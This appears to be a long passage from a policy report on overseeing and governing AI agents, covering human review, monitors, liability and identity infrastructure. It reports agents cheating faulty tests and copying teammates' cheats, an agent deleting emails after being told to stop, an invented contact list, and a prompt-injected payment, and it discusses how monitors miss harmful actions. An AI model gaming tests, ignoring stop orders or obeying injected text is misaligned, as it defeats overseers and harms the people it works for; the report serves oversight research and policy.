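Special access would also make supervisors depend in another way on the companies they supervise. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data during its assessment of Anthropic. Nothing suggests that this distorted the results. Still, a public authority would be wise to repeat its most important analyses with another company's model, or one it runs itself, before relying on them in a case against the developer.

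## Whether people can oversee agents that act at machine speed

Nearly every framework for agents, from the EU's AI Act to China's three classes of decision, relies on a person to oversee at least some of the work. But firms that run agents are as short of human attention as the authorities that supervise them, and such rules protect people only if the overseer notices a harmful action in time to prevent or undo it.

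### Approval, interruption and later review

A person can approve each action before the agent takes it, watch the agent and interrupt it, or review the results afterwards. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners vary their oversight with the risk, the importance of the task, their trust in the agent and the time they have.

Approval in advance suits actions that nobody can undo, such as a payment to a stranger's account. It is the slowest method, because the agent must wait for a person to answer. Interruption suits long jobs in which damage builds up. If an agent is misfiling 20,000 documents, someone who notices after the first 200 can stop it before it misfiles the rest, but nobody can interrupt a bank transfer that takes less than a second. Later review is enough when the firm can undo the agent's changes, such as edits to a draft or a calendar.

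But a reversible action can lead to an irreversible one. At an evening review, the furniture maker could have restored its supplier's old bank details, but by then the agent would already have paid the thief. The review would have prevented the loss if the firm had also delayed payments to newly changed accounts by a day. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) add in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that once a firm has committed itself to another organisation or handed over data, it needs the other side's cooperation, a contractual remedy or a court to reverse the action.

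Irreversible actions may be rare enough for people to check. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool uses appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 10,000 actions would need about 80 approvals. But almost half of the sample was software engineering, and Anthropic's own model classified the actions. The share is probably much higher for a purchasing agent, whose orders and payments all affect another company.

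### The arithmetic of alarms

Many firms will use an automated monitor to decide which actions a person should see. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions in a day, one of which is harmful, and the monitor catches 95% of harmful actions but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

The monitor raises about 100 false alarms (1% of 9,999) and an average of 0.95 real ones. Reviewing them at two minutes each takes more than three hours. Only about one alarm in 106 is real, and on one day in 20 the monitor misses the harmful action, so the reviewer cannot find it by checking the alarms.

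A second reviewer would halve each person's workload but wouldn't change the number of alarms or the chance that each one is real. Narrowing the agent's permissions changes both. Suppose 9,000 of the actions only involve reading and sorting documents, and the owner removes the agent's ability to send or change anything during that work. The monitor can then check only the other 1,000 actions. It raises about 11 alarms, which take 22 minutes to review, and roughly one in 12 is real. If the narrower permissions also make the harmful action impossible, the monitor no longer needs to detect it.

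Real monitors face a trade-off between false alarms and missed harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast filter followed by a slower check of the actions it flags. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions and missed harm on 52 real cases where the agent went beyond what its user wanted. The table applies those error rates to the same invented day.

| Monitor | Actions checked | Alarms | Review time | Chance of missing the harmful action |
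|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented monitor | 10,000 | 101 | 3 hours 22 minutes | 5% |
| Invented monitor, narrower permissions | 1,000 | 11 | 22 minutes | 5% |
| Claude Code, fast filter only | 10,000 | 851 | About 28 hours | 6.6% |
| Claude Code, both stages | 10,000 | 41 | 1 hour 22 minutes | 17% |

The slower check removes most of the false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. The 17% figure is rough because it is based on few cases.

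When its monitor raises an alarm, Claude Code refuses the action and lets the agent look for another way to do the job. A person takes over only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. This greatly reduces how much people have to review, but it also gives a persistent agent several chances to find a harmful action that the monitor misses.

### How people supervise agents in practice

People tend to give agents more freedom as they gain experience using them. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving actions to monitoring them. That is plausible, but they may also take on harder jobs that need more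 correction, and 17% of interruptions occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

By August, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users who received requests approved 97% of them, but they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed. A plan is easier to judge than a single command, which may reveal very little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a set-up script, which looks routine even though the script could contain anything. The paper analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking.

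Most requests are safe, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one approval request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the automated monitor caught 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

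The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Anthropic also published the results to justify making its monitor the default. Low stakes could explain much of the poor overall score, but they are a weaker explanation for the decline during long sessions.

People did better in a much shorter test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved each action, and another relied on an automated reviewer. A third group set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for actions such as spending money and deleting things.

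The group with standing rules blocked the smallest share of excessive actions, 20 percentage points less than the people who reviewed each action. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" and then approved most of what the agent asked for. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. The people who reviewed each action blocked, if anything, slightly more than the automated reviewer, perhaps because 18 requests are too few to tire anyone.

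Attentive reviewers can also miss faults. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced defective code. The participants readily noticed defects that caused a visible failure, but often missed those that passed the automatic checks, and remained confident in their judgement. Asking reviewers how careful they were, or counting the requests they handled, therefore cannot show that a firm's oversight works.

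### Using human attention where it helps

Asking people to review more actions can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request and finds that the safest policy is to send the reviewer only some of the risky actions. The finding comes from a model rather than a study of real reviewers, but Anthropic's testers showed a similar decline. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft advised American officials to reserve human review for high-impact or uncertain actions. It also describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attackers wearing reviewers down with requests.

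Firms can manage reviewers' attention as they manage other limited resources. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and slowing the agents down or adding staff when requests exceed it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating people between tasks, having them regularly do the work without AI, and not letting anyone who benefits from an approval give it.

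Reid and colleagues' most useful proposal for an outside supervisor is probably to plant known bad actions among the requests and count how many the reviewers catch. If a bank's staff catch two of 20 planted payments, an inspector has good evidence that the approval step is mostly a formality.

Anthropic argues that regulators should ask whether people can monitor agents and intervene, rather than require human approval of every action. Although the company sells agents and benefits from fewer interruptions, the evidence supports its position on routine actions, but not removing people from the few irreversible decisions. Even Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

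### Stop switches, rollbacks and fixed limits

If oversight fails, a firm may still hope to stop the agent or undo its actions. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that either will work reliably. For a stop switch to trigger automatically, someone must specify the dangerous events in advance, but agents often work in situations that nobody foresaw. A rollback needs an earlier safe state to return to, and there may be none once an agent has moved money or disclosed a secret.

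The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give overseers a "stop" button or something similar that halts the system "in a safe state". The Act does less to ensure that anyone will use the button. Deployers must suspend the system if certain risks arise, but Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear duty for them to carry out all the oversight measures that the provider specifies.

Their objection is strongest against automatic triggers tied to particular faults. It applies less to a market circuit breaker, which responds to falling prices whatever the cause, or to a stop button, which a person can press without having predicted the problem. But a stop button works only if the person notices in time and the system obeys. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting her emails anyway and carried on when she told it to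 stop. Cutting off its access to the mailbox would have stopped it.

The best reply to Gardhouse and colleagues is that permissions, spending limits and access controls constrain an agent even when nobody has foreseen how it will go wrong. Mohanty mentions a cap on what an agent may spend on party supplies. If the furniture maker's bank enforced a limit of 5,000 euros a day, the limit would hold whether the agent had misread an invoice or been hijacked by a thief.

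The firm would still have lost 4,800 euros on the first day and could have lost as much again on the next. A limit reduces the damage and gives someone time to use the stop switch, but it does not replace the switch. A limit also fails if the agent can get around it, for example with stolen credentials, as in the Hugging Face breach. Some harms are hard to cap. A firm can restrict how many customers an agent may email in an hour, but the advice in those emails could still be wrong.

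### How cheating spreads among agents

Agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's output, so one agent's bad behaviour can influence the rest. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this, with 20,111 agents. Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment beforehand. An agent here means one session of an AI model, counted again in each round. About 80% of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

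Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty automatic test, which correct code would fail. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Any agent that passed the test had therefore cheated, for example by writing in the wrong answer the test required.

In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. The system labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one. The table combines results from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

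| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| Honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Team members also cheated without an example to copy. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% did so. Vaid traced this largely to a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 team members who had an empty record and were not given the sentence.

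Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheat in each and let every agent see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. But in a separate team experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record had already labelled the cheat as accepted.

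Cheating sometimes carried over to new work. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. The difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. No agent in the large networks cheated on a second problem.

These experiments used only programming problems, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. The results also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

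Cheating has also spread in less artificial settings. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent discovered a way to fool the automatic grader. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

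The evidence is less clear from OpenAI's runaway agents, which shared exploits on an improvised message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may therefore have encouraged agents that were already misbehaving.

A supervisor who tested Vaid's main model alone would have measured a 7% cheating rate and had no warning of the 94%. Checking each piece of work would not have solved the problem either, because many agents copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and giving honest agents a way to warn the team before the code is accepted. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but the experiments did not test this.

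### The Australian framework for interacting agents

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned Reid and colleagues, of the Gradient Institute, to study groups of agents. In August 2026 it released the resulting framework as the Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication. The framework distinguishes three settings according to who can control the agents:

- Singular governance: one organisation controls every agent, so it can test, change or stop the whole system.
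- Federated governance: agents from several organisations meet under agreed rules, for example in an online marketplace. Each organisation controls only its own agents, and the marketplace has to deal with problems that arise between them.
- Open environments: agents meet on the internet without a common authority, and a firm has to treat unfamiliar agents as untrustworthy until it can verify them.

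Reid and colleagues argue that agents that are safe individually do not necessarily form a safe system. In one experiment, OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people and asked another agent to look it up. That agent created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Looking for a file that another agent has mentioned is sensible, so a check of any one searching agent might have found little wrong.

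Groups of agents are also harder to stop. If one agent starts several others and its owner then shuts it down, the others may keep running unnoticed. Reid and colleagues recommend that shutting down the first agent should also shut down those it started. Every agent should also have a time limit, and the platform should cap how many agents can run and what resources they can use.

They also want organisations to test the assembled system, starting with a few agents in an isolated environment and introducing faults, such as corrupted messages, to see whether errors spread. Such testing is expensive because the number of possible situations grows very quickly with the number of agents, and the same starting point can lead to different results. A supervisor could reasonably demand these tests from a bank that runs 50 connected agents, but they would be excessive for a furniture maker that runs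 one.

Where one organisation governs all the agents, a supervisor can hold it responsible for testing the whole system. In a marketplace, the supervisor would need to examine the operator as well as the participants, because no participant can see all the interactions. In open environments, nobody can test the whole system, and examining firms one by one would miss how their agents interact.

A firm can also end up in a more difficult setting without changing anything itself. The furniture maker's purchasing agent deals with people at the timber supplier. If the supplier starts using its own agent to reply, the two agents form a system that neither company has tested, but an inspector at the furniture maker would find the same software and permissions as before.

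## Who answers when an agent causes harm

If the furniture maker's agent and the timber supplier's agent together misdirected a payment, each company could blame the other, or the firms that built the agents. Liability law decides who has to compensate whom. It matters to supervisors because no authority can inspect every agent, and a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it even without an inspection. Liability also affects which records companies keep. A provider that has to prove it was careful will keep its logs, but one that pays only if a customer proves it was careless may prefer to keep very little.

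### Fault, strict liability and the law of agency

Under fault-based liability, the injured party normally has to prove that the defendant took too little care and that this caused the loss. Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it was careful, though the injured party still has to prove the harm and its cause. Product liability is usually strict but applies only if the product was defective.

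The law of agency covers people who act for others. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) describes the common-law version, in which a principal agrees that a representative may act on its behalf and under its control, and the representative's acts can then change the principal's legal position. If a furniture maker's human buyer orders timber within her authority, the firm must pay for it.

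Agency law fits AI agents only by analogy, because software is not a legal person and cannot agree to represent anyone, owe duties or pay damages. Kolt (2025), in an article also called *Governing AI Agents*, cites an influential American summary of this law that treats programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". He uses agency law to identify problems and does not argue that courts should apply it directly.

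In one of his examples, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. The instruction doesn't specify what the agent may sell, to whom or how. By law, a human representative should interpret such an instruction reasonably, ask when it is unclear, disclose important facts and put the principal's interests first. These are sensible design goals for an AI agent too. The furniture maker's agent failed to meet them when it treated a stranger's hidden text as an instruction from its owner.

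The analogy is weaker for remedies. A principal can pay a human representative a commission, watch her work, and dismiss or sue her. Kolt doubts that payment or penalties would influence software in the same way, and agents may act too fast for anyone to watch.

Agency law could even reward carelessness, because a principal's liability for a representative's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal has. Kolt quotes a warning that operators of AI could escape liability by failing to control it. He finds it more useful to apply another rule, which makes a principal liable for carelessness in selecting, training or supervising its representative. Under that rule, the furniture maker could be at fault for letting its agent change bank details unchecked, even though it never authorised the theft. The rule covers only foreseeable harm, which Kolt thinks may be too narrow for unpredictable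 systems. That limit would matter little in the furniture maker's case, since prompt injection is a well-known attack.

It may also be unclear who the principal is. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Anat Lior's test, which considers a party's involvement, its power to supervise and its ability to control the agent directly. The furniture maker sets the permissions and the provider can change the software, so both could qualify. The review points out that this debate relies heavily on common law and leaves out other legal traditions.

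### The Chinese court's opinion

China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion of 24 articles on AI disputes on 7 September 2026. The opinion treats people and companies as responsible, never the AI itself. It does not create new law, but it guides judges in applying existing law and has considerable practical authority, according to Zhao in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*.

Liability depends on fault unless a statute provides otherwise. In its official text (2026), the Supreme People's Court tells judges to consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, what risks it posed, and what its developer and provider did, or could have done, to prevent harm. Judges should also consider how well the user could foresee and control the damage. Zhao reports that the court wanted to avoid discouraging innovation with excessive liability while the technology is young.

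Sun Haoliang's commentary *规则转译* (2026) explains that self-driving cars, as physical products, fall under product liability, whereas generative AI generally falls under the fault rule because it produces information and does not injure people directly. The fault rule still applies in medicine and finance, where the higher risk only raises the standard of care. An AI agent that makes purchases would probably fall under the fault rule too, although the reasoning suits a chatbot better than software that can spend a user's money.

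The opinion also adapts a rule for online platforms. When generative AI produces content that damages someone's reputation or privacy, the provider becomes liable if it fails to act promptly after the victim notifies it. The notice must include initial evidence and the victim's real identity. A user who deliberately prompts the AI to produce harmful content is liable as well. A court official quoted in 央视新闻's *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担？* (2026) argued that providers cannot predict and check every output in advance, but can act once they know about a problem.

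This works for a chatbot that keeps repeating a false accusation. It would do little for the furniture maker, whose money was gone before anyone could send a notice. Judges may also hold a provider jointly liable without a notice if it knew or should have known of an obvious infringement, as the court's newspaper (2026) reports. But that provision is about users who misuse an online service, so a court would have to interpret it broadly to cover a thief who reaches an agent by email.

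The rules on evidence are more helpful. Sun notes that courts can collect evidence that a party cannot obtain itself. If a company refuses without good reason to produce electronic data it holds, the court may presume that the other side's claim is true. A provider that withheld an agent's logs could therefore lose the case.

Copyright cases have a more detailed rule. The person whose work was copied must first show that the AI produced the disputed content and that this content closely resembles the original. According to China Youth Daily (2026), a developer that denies infringement must then provide evidence about its training data, its training process and how the model works. The victim of a misdirected payment would have to rely on the general rules.

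### European product liability

The EU has a stricter rule, but it covers fewer losses. The 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and expressly includes software and AI systems. Manufacturers are liable for defects even if they were careful, including defects that arise from later updates under their control. Makers of defective components can be liable too.

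The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that the defect or link is likely.

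However, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data they do not use professionally. A family whose agent deleted its photographs might have a case. The furniture maker would not, because it is a company and lost only money. A traveller whose agent booked a flight to the wrong city would also have no case, because the traveller lost only money.

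The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. So each member state's contract and fault rules still mostly govern purely financial losses, which are probably the most common harm from agents that shop and pay.

### Companies held to what their systems said or did

In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for its website chatbot. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and found that the airline had taken too little care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including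 interest and fees.

The Hangzhou Internet Court reached a different result in China's first case about an AI "hallucination", or invented answer. A chatbot gave a user wrong information about a university campus and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. The court held that the chatbot could not make a binding promise for its provider, and that the provider was not at fault. The court's newspaper contrasts this with another case, in which a provider was liable after its AI invented a criminal offence.

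The first two cases are fairly easy to reconcile because the chatbots served different purposes. Air Canada used its chatbot to explain its own fares to its customers, who had good reason to rely on it. The Chinese company offered a general assistant, and few people would expect the company to stake 100,000 yuan on the assistant's answers being right. A purchasing agent is closer to Air Canada's chatbot, because its owner has chosen it to deal with suppliers.

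An American case raises the question of whether an AI supplier can be liable along with its customers. Derek Mobley sued Workday, a software company, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him when he applied for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had delegated part of their hiring decisions to it. This theory treats the company as the legal agent, since software cannot be one. The judge did not decide whether the tools discriminated.

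### Who would pay for the redirected invoice

The thief owes the furniture maker its 4,800 euros but is unlikely to be found. The timber supplier can normally still demand payment, because paying a stranger does not settle the debt. The furniture maker therefore bears the loss unless it can make someone else cover it.

The table sets out what it would have to prove. The strict rules in the last column are hypothetical here, since the EU directive does not cover this loss.

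| Possible payer | Under fault-based rules | Under a strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agent provider | It broke the contract or took too little care, for example by letting an email change bank details without confirmation | A defect in the agent caused the loss, or, under a broader rule, simply that the agent's action did |
| Model developer | It owed a duty to a firm it had no contract with, and a careful developer would have made the model resist the hidden text | A defect in the model caused the loss |
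| Tool maker | It carelessly designed the email tool, for example by passing on invisible text without marking it | A defect in the tool caused the loss |
| Bank | It skipped a required check or ignored clear signs of fraud | The payment was a fraud that the law requires banks to reimburse |

The provider is the most promising party to sue, because it designed the payment process and has a contract with the furniture maker. It could reply that the furniture maker chose the 5,000-euro limit and could have required approval. A court might then reduce the compensation, and the contract might cap it at a few months' fees.

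The furniture maker has no contract with the model developer, and many legal systems make it hard to recover purely financial losses without one. The developer could also argue that no model reliably resists every hidden instruction, so the provider should have added its own checks. That argument would help the furniture maker's case against the provider.

The tool maker may be a volunteer. According to *以人为本智能向善* (2026), the Chinese opinion lets courts excuse people who supply free open-source code and disclose its functions and security risks, although the provision appears in the opinion's section on intellectual property. The EU directive also exempts free open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. A provider that builds such a tool into its product can still be liable for the resulting harm.

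Since October 2025, euro-area banks have had to check that the payee's name matches the account number and warn the payer if it does not. If the furniture maker's bank failed to do this, it might have to refund the money. But if it sent a warning and the agent carried on, it would have met its obligation. Rules that rely on warnings work poorly when the warnings go to software that is not designed to stop for them.

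Britain has something close to strict liability for this kind of fraud. Since October 2024, its banks have had to reimburse consumers, small charities and businesses with fewer than ten employees for most transfers that a fraudster tricked them into making, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks share the cost. The furniture maker, with twelve employees, would be too large to qualify, and it is uncertain how the rule would apply if the fraudster tricked an agent rather than a person.

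Whatever the rule, a lawsuit over 4,800 euros against companies in several countries would probably cost more than it recovered. Moffatt could pursue a much smaller sum because British Columbia has an inexpensive online tribunal.

### Where responsibility should lie

Mohanty calls liability the most contested issue in agent governance. Model developers told him that responsibility should lie "closest to where the agentic action is being performed", which usually means with the deployer. Developers often cannot see how customers use their models, and contracts may forbid them to look. Deployers answer that developers design the safeguards and decide how customers may use the agents.

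Making the deployer pay encourages it to limit an agent's permissions and check unusual payments. It also lets outsiders simply claim from the company they dealt with. Mohanty cites a Reserve Bank of India report suggesting that regulated financial firms should remain liable for their customers' losses. This suits a bank, which can test an agent and negotiate with its supplier. A furniture maker can do neither, so the same rule might lead it to avoid agents, or to use them and hope nothing goes wrong.

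It may be better to put some of the cost on whoever controls the design, as an invented example shows. Suppose one customer in 200 loses 4,800 euros in this way each year, an average of 24 euros per customer. The provider could prevent the thefts with a confirmation step that costs three euros per customer, while a customer acting alone would have to spend 60 euros on extra checks. If customers bear the losses, they will not spend 60 euros to save 24, and the provider has little reason to spend three unless buyers can tell which agents are safer. If the provider bears the losses, it will add the step.

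Full liability for designers has drawbacks too. Customers would have less reason to set sensible payment limits, and a small software company could go bankrupt after one attack on many customers. Kolt warns that if specialised agents are held to a higher standard than general ones, large developers might stop building them to avoid the extra liability and leave the work to smaller companies with fewer resources to make them safe.

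He proposes allocating liability by each party's ability to prevent harm and to pay compensation afterwards. The Chinese court similarly asks judges to divide responsibility among developers, providers and users, taking account of how control differs between kinds of models. If a defect and the driver's fault together cause an accident during assisted driving, the opinion allows claims against both the driver and the manufacturer or seller, according to Internet Info Agency's *Supreme Court Issues First Judicial Rules on AI* (2026). The law professor Shen Weixing explains in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026) that each pays according to its share of responsibility, or equally if nobody can determine the shares. If a court applied the equal split to the furniture maker and its provider, each might pay 2,400 euros.

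Sharing by control is the fairest of these approaches in principle, but it can be expensive to apply. Mohanty describes a hypothetical bank where one agent accepts an attacker's fake customers, a second grants them credit and a third pays out the money. If a different supplier built each agent, the second and third suppliers could each say their agent had correctly relied on the one before it, and experts might spend months working out each supplier's share.

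A sensible compromise would let the victim claim the whole loss, minus the share it was responsible for, from the provider it has a contract with. The provider would then recover what it can from the developer and the tool maker. It is better placed than the victim to do so, because it has contracts with its suppliers and understands the system. A small provider would probably need insurance, and before selling it a policy, an insurer would have good reason to ask how the provider's agent confirms a change of bank details.

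## Identity, permissions and logs: the technical parts of a shared security infrastructure

An insurer needs to check how an agent confirms a change of bank details, a bank needs to check the payment orders it receives from the agent, and a supervisor investigating a theft needs to check what the agent did. At present, they mostly have to rely on records that the agent's provider keeps in its own format and may be able to edit. Technical systems outside the agent could give them evidence they can verify themselves.

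Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare such systems to traffic lights and speed cameras, and the training of AI models to driving lessons. Roads need both, because some drivers ignore what they learned. They identify three functions for this infrastructure:

- Attribution: tying an agent's actions, and facts about the agent, to a person or company that answers for it.
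- Interaction: shaping how agents deal with others, for example through a checkpoint where a person or program can reject an action.
- Response: detecting harmful actions and remedying them, for example by reversing a payment.

Identity credentials mainly serve the first function, permissions the second and logs the third. Some of these tools work even if nobody else adopts them. The furniture maker could narrow its purchasing agent's permissions right away, but a signed identity for the agent is of little use until the company's bank and suppliers can read it.

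### How a signed credential works

A credential is a small digital file of claims, such as "this agent works for this company", signed by whoever issued it. The issuer signs it with a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the issuer signed the file and that nobody has changed it since.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose linking an agent to its user with three such credentials, which they call tokens. Their design extends OpenID Connect, a standard that lets people log in to one website with an account from another. If the furniture maker's bank supported the design, a payment would work like this:

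1. The firm's owner logs in to an identity provider, which issues a signed token that identifies her.
2. She registers the purchasing agent with the identity provider, or the software company does so in the background. The agent gets its own token, with a unique identifier and details such as its model, its provider and its known limits.
3. The owner signs a third token, the delegation token. It contains references to the first two and sets out what the agent may do and until when.
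4. The agent presents the tokens to the bank. The bank checks the signatures, the references and the expiry time, and asks whether anyone has revoked the authorisation.
5. The bank compares the payment order with the agent's permissions and either pays or refuses.

A related proposal, *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), includes a sample token for an email assistant. The token identifies the model (GPT-4), the provider (OpenAI) and the user who delegated the work. It allows the assistant to view a calendar and to read and draft emails, but not send them. It is valid for 24 hours.

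The identifier in that token belongs to one "instance" of the agent, a running copy with its own user, tools and memory. A bank could therefore block one hijacked purchasing agent without cutting off the provider's other customers. Chan and colleagues also favour identifying instances, because two copies of the same agent can behave differently.

Revocation cancels a credential before it expires, but it works only if the service receiving the credential checks whether it has been revoked. Suppose a thief copies an agent's 24-hour token just after the identity provider issues it, and the owner revokes it ten minutes later. A bank that checked only the expiry time would keep accepting the token for almost a day. With five-minute tokens, the thief would have five minutes at most, but the agent would need 288 new tokens a day and would stop working whenever the identity provider was offline.

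A token can also be designed to be useless to a thief from the start. *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity by two NIST security specialists, warns that many agents carry long-lived keys, often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. It recommends "proof of possession", in which the agent must also sign each request with a secret key that it never sends. A thief who copied only the token could not produce that signature. This does not stop prompt injection, because a hijacked agent still has its key and signs the attacker's request itself.

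### Permissions that narrow at each hand-off

OAuth 2.0, the main standard for delegated access on the web, lets a calendar service read a traveller's bookings from an airline without her airline password. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that the standard fits agents badly because it assumes that a person is present to consent and that authority passes only once, from one program to one service. Agents often act long after anyone has consented, and call several services for a single job.

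Developers who use OAuth unchanged therefore tend to let the agent reuse its user's token, or give it a broad key that never changes. In the first case, the service's records show the user acting, even when the agent acted alone. In the second, the agent can do far more than the job requires.

South and colleagues separate limits on tasks, such as "buy timber at a fair price", from limits on resources, such as "may read the supplier file but not change it". They prefer limits that ordinary software can enforce, an approach also taken in Singapore's framework, so they recommend building on resource limits. A language model could translate the owner's plain instructions into precise rules, which the owner would review before they took effect.

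A good authorisation for the furniture maker's agent might allow payments of up to 5,000 euros per invoice, only to accounts on a list the owner has signed, and only until six o'clock that evening. Some payment companies already sell a cruder version. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, mentions a Stripe toolkit that lets an agent generate a single-use virtual card.

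The purchasing agent might hand the payment to a second agent that specialises in payments. Passing on its own token is easiest, but then the payment agent can also read the mailbox, and the bank cannot tell which of the two acted. A safer method is to attach a new, narrower authorisation to the original one.

| Hand-off | Who signs | What the authorisation allows |
|---|---|---|
| Owner to purchasing agent | Owner | Payments of up to 5,000 euros per invoice to listed accounts, until 18:00 |
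| Purchasing agent to payment agent | Purchasing agent | One payment of 4,800 euros to one account, within ten minutes |

The bank would check both signatures and confirm that the second authorisation stays within the first. If the purchasing agent had fallen for the doctored email and named the thief's account, the bank would see that the account was not on the owner's list and refuse to pay. Without the list, both authorisations would be valid and the bank would pay. A signed chain shows who passed authority to whom, but not whether someone deceived an agent.

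The bank must also check whether the owner has revoked the first authorisation, since cancelling it should cancel everything that depends on it.

Such a chain would help with what Gardhouse and colleagues call the "many hands" problem, in which so many companies build and run parts of an agent that none is clearly accountable for the result. But *AI Identity* finds no widely deployed token format that contains a verifiable chain of this kind. NIST's specialists point to Transaction Tokens, a specification whose developers are still working out how to pass authorisation from one agent to the next and narrow it along the way.

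### What a log should contain and how to expose tampering

A useful log entry records the time, the agent, the authorisation it relied on, the tool it called, and the result. It should also record where the information behind the action came from. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper for a possible NIST project, lists tracking the sources of an agent's prompts and data among the project's areas of interest.

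In the furniture maker's case, a log that contained only "supplier details updated" and "invoice paid" would look routine. If the log also recorded the source of the update, an email from an outside address, an investigator could find the attack in minutes.

Booth and colleagues also ask how agents could record their "intent". Such a record would be helpful, but an investigator should treat an agent's stated reason as a claim to check, because a model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with why it acted.

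Chained hashes make it hard to alter a log without being noticed. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, and changing one character produces a completely different one. In a chained log, the computer calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry's text and the previous entry's fingerprint. The example below uses invented four-character fingerprints, but real ones are commonly 64 characters long.

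| Entry | Event | Previous fingerprint | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads an email from an outside address | 0000 | 81f2 |
| 2 | Agent replaces the supplier's bank details, citing entry 1 | 81f2 | c40a |
| 3 | Agent orders a payment of 4,800 euros to the new account | c40a | 5e97 |

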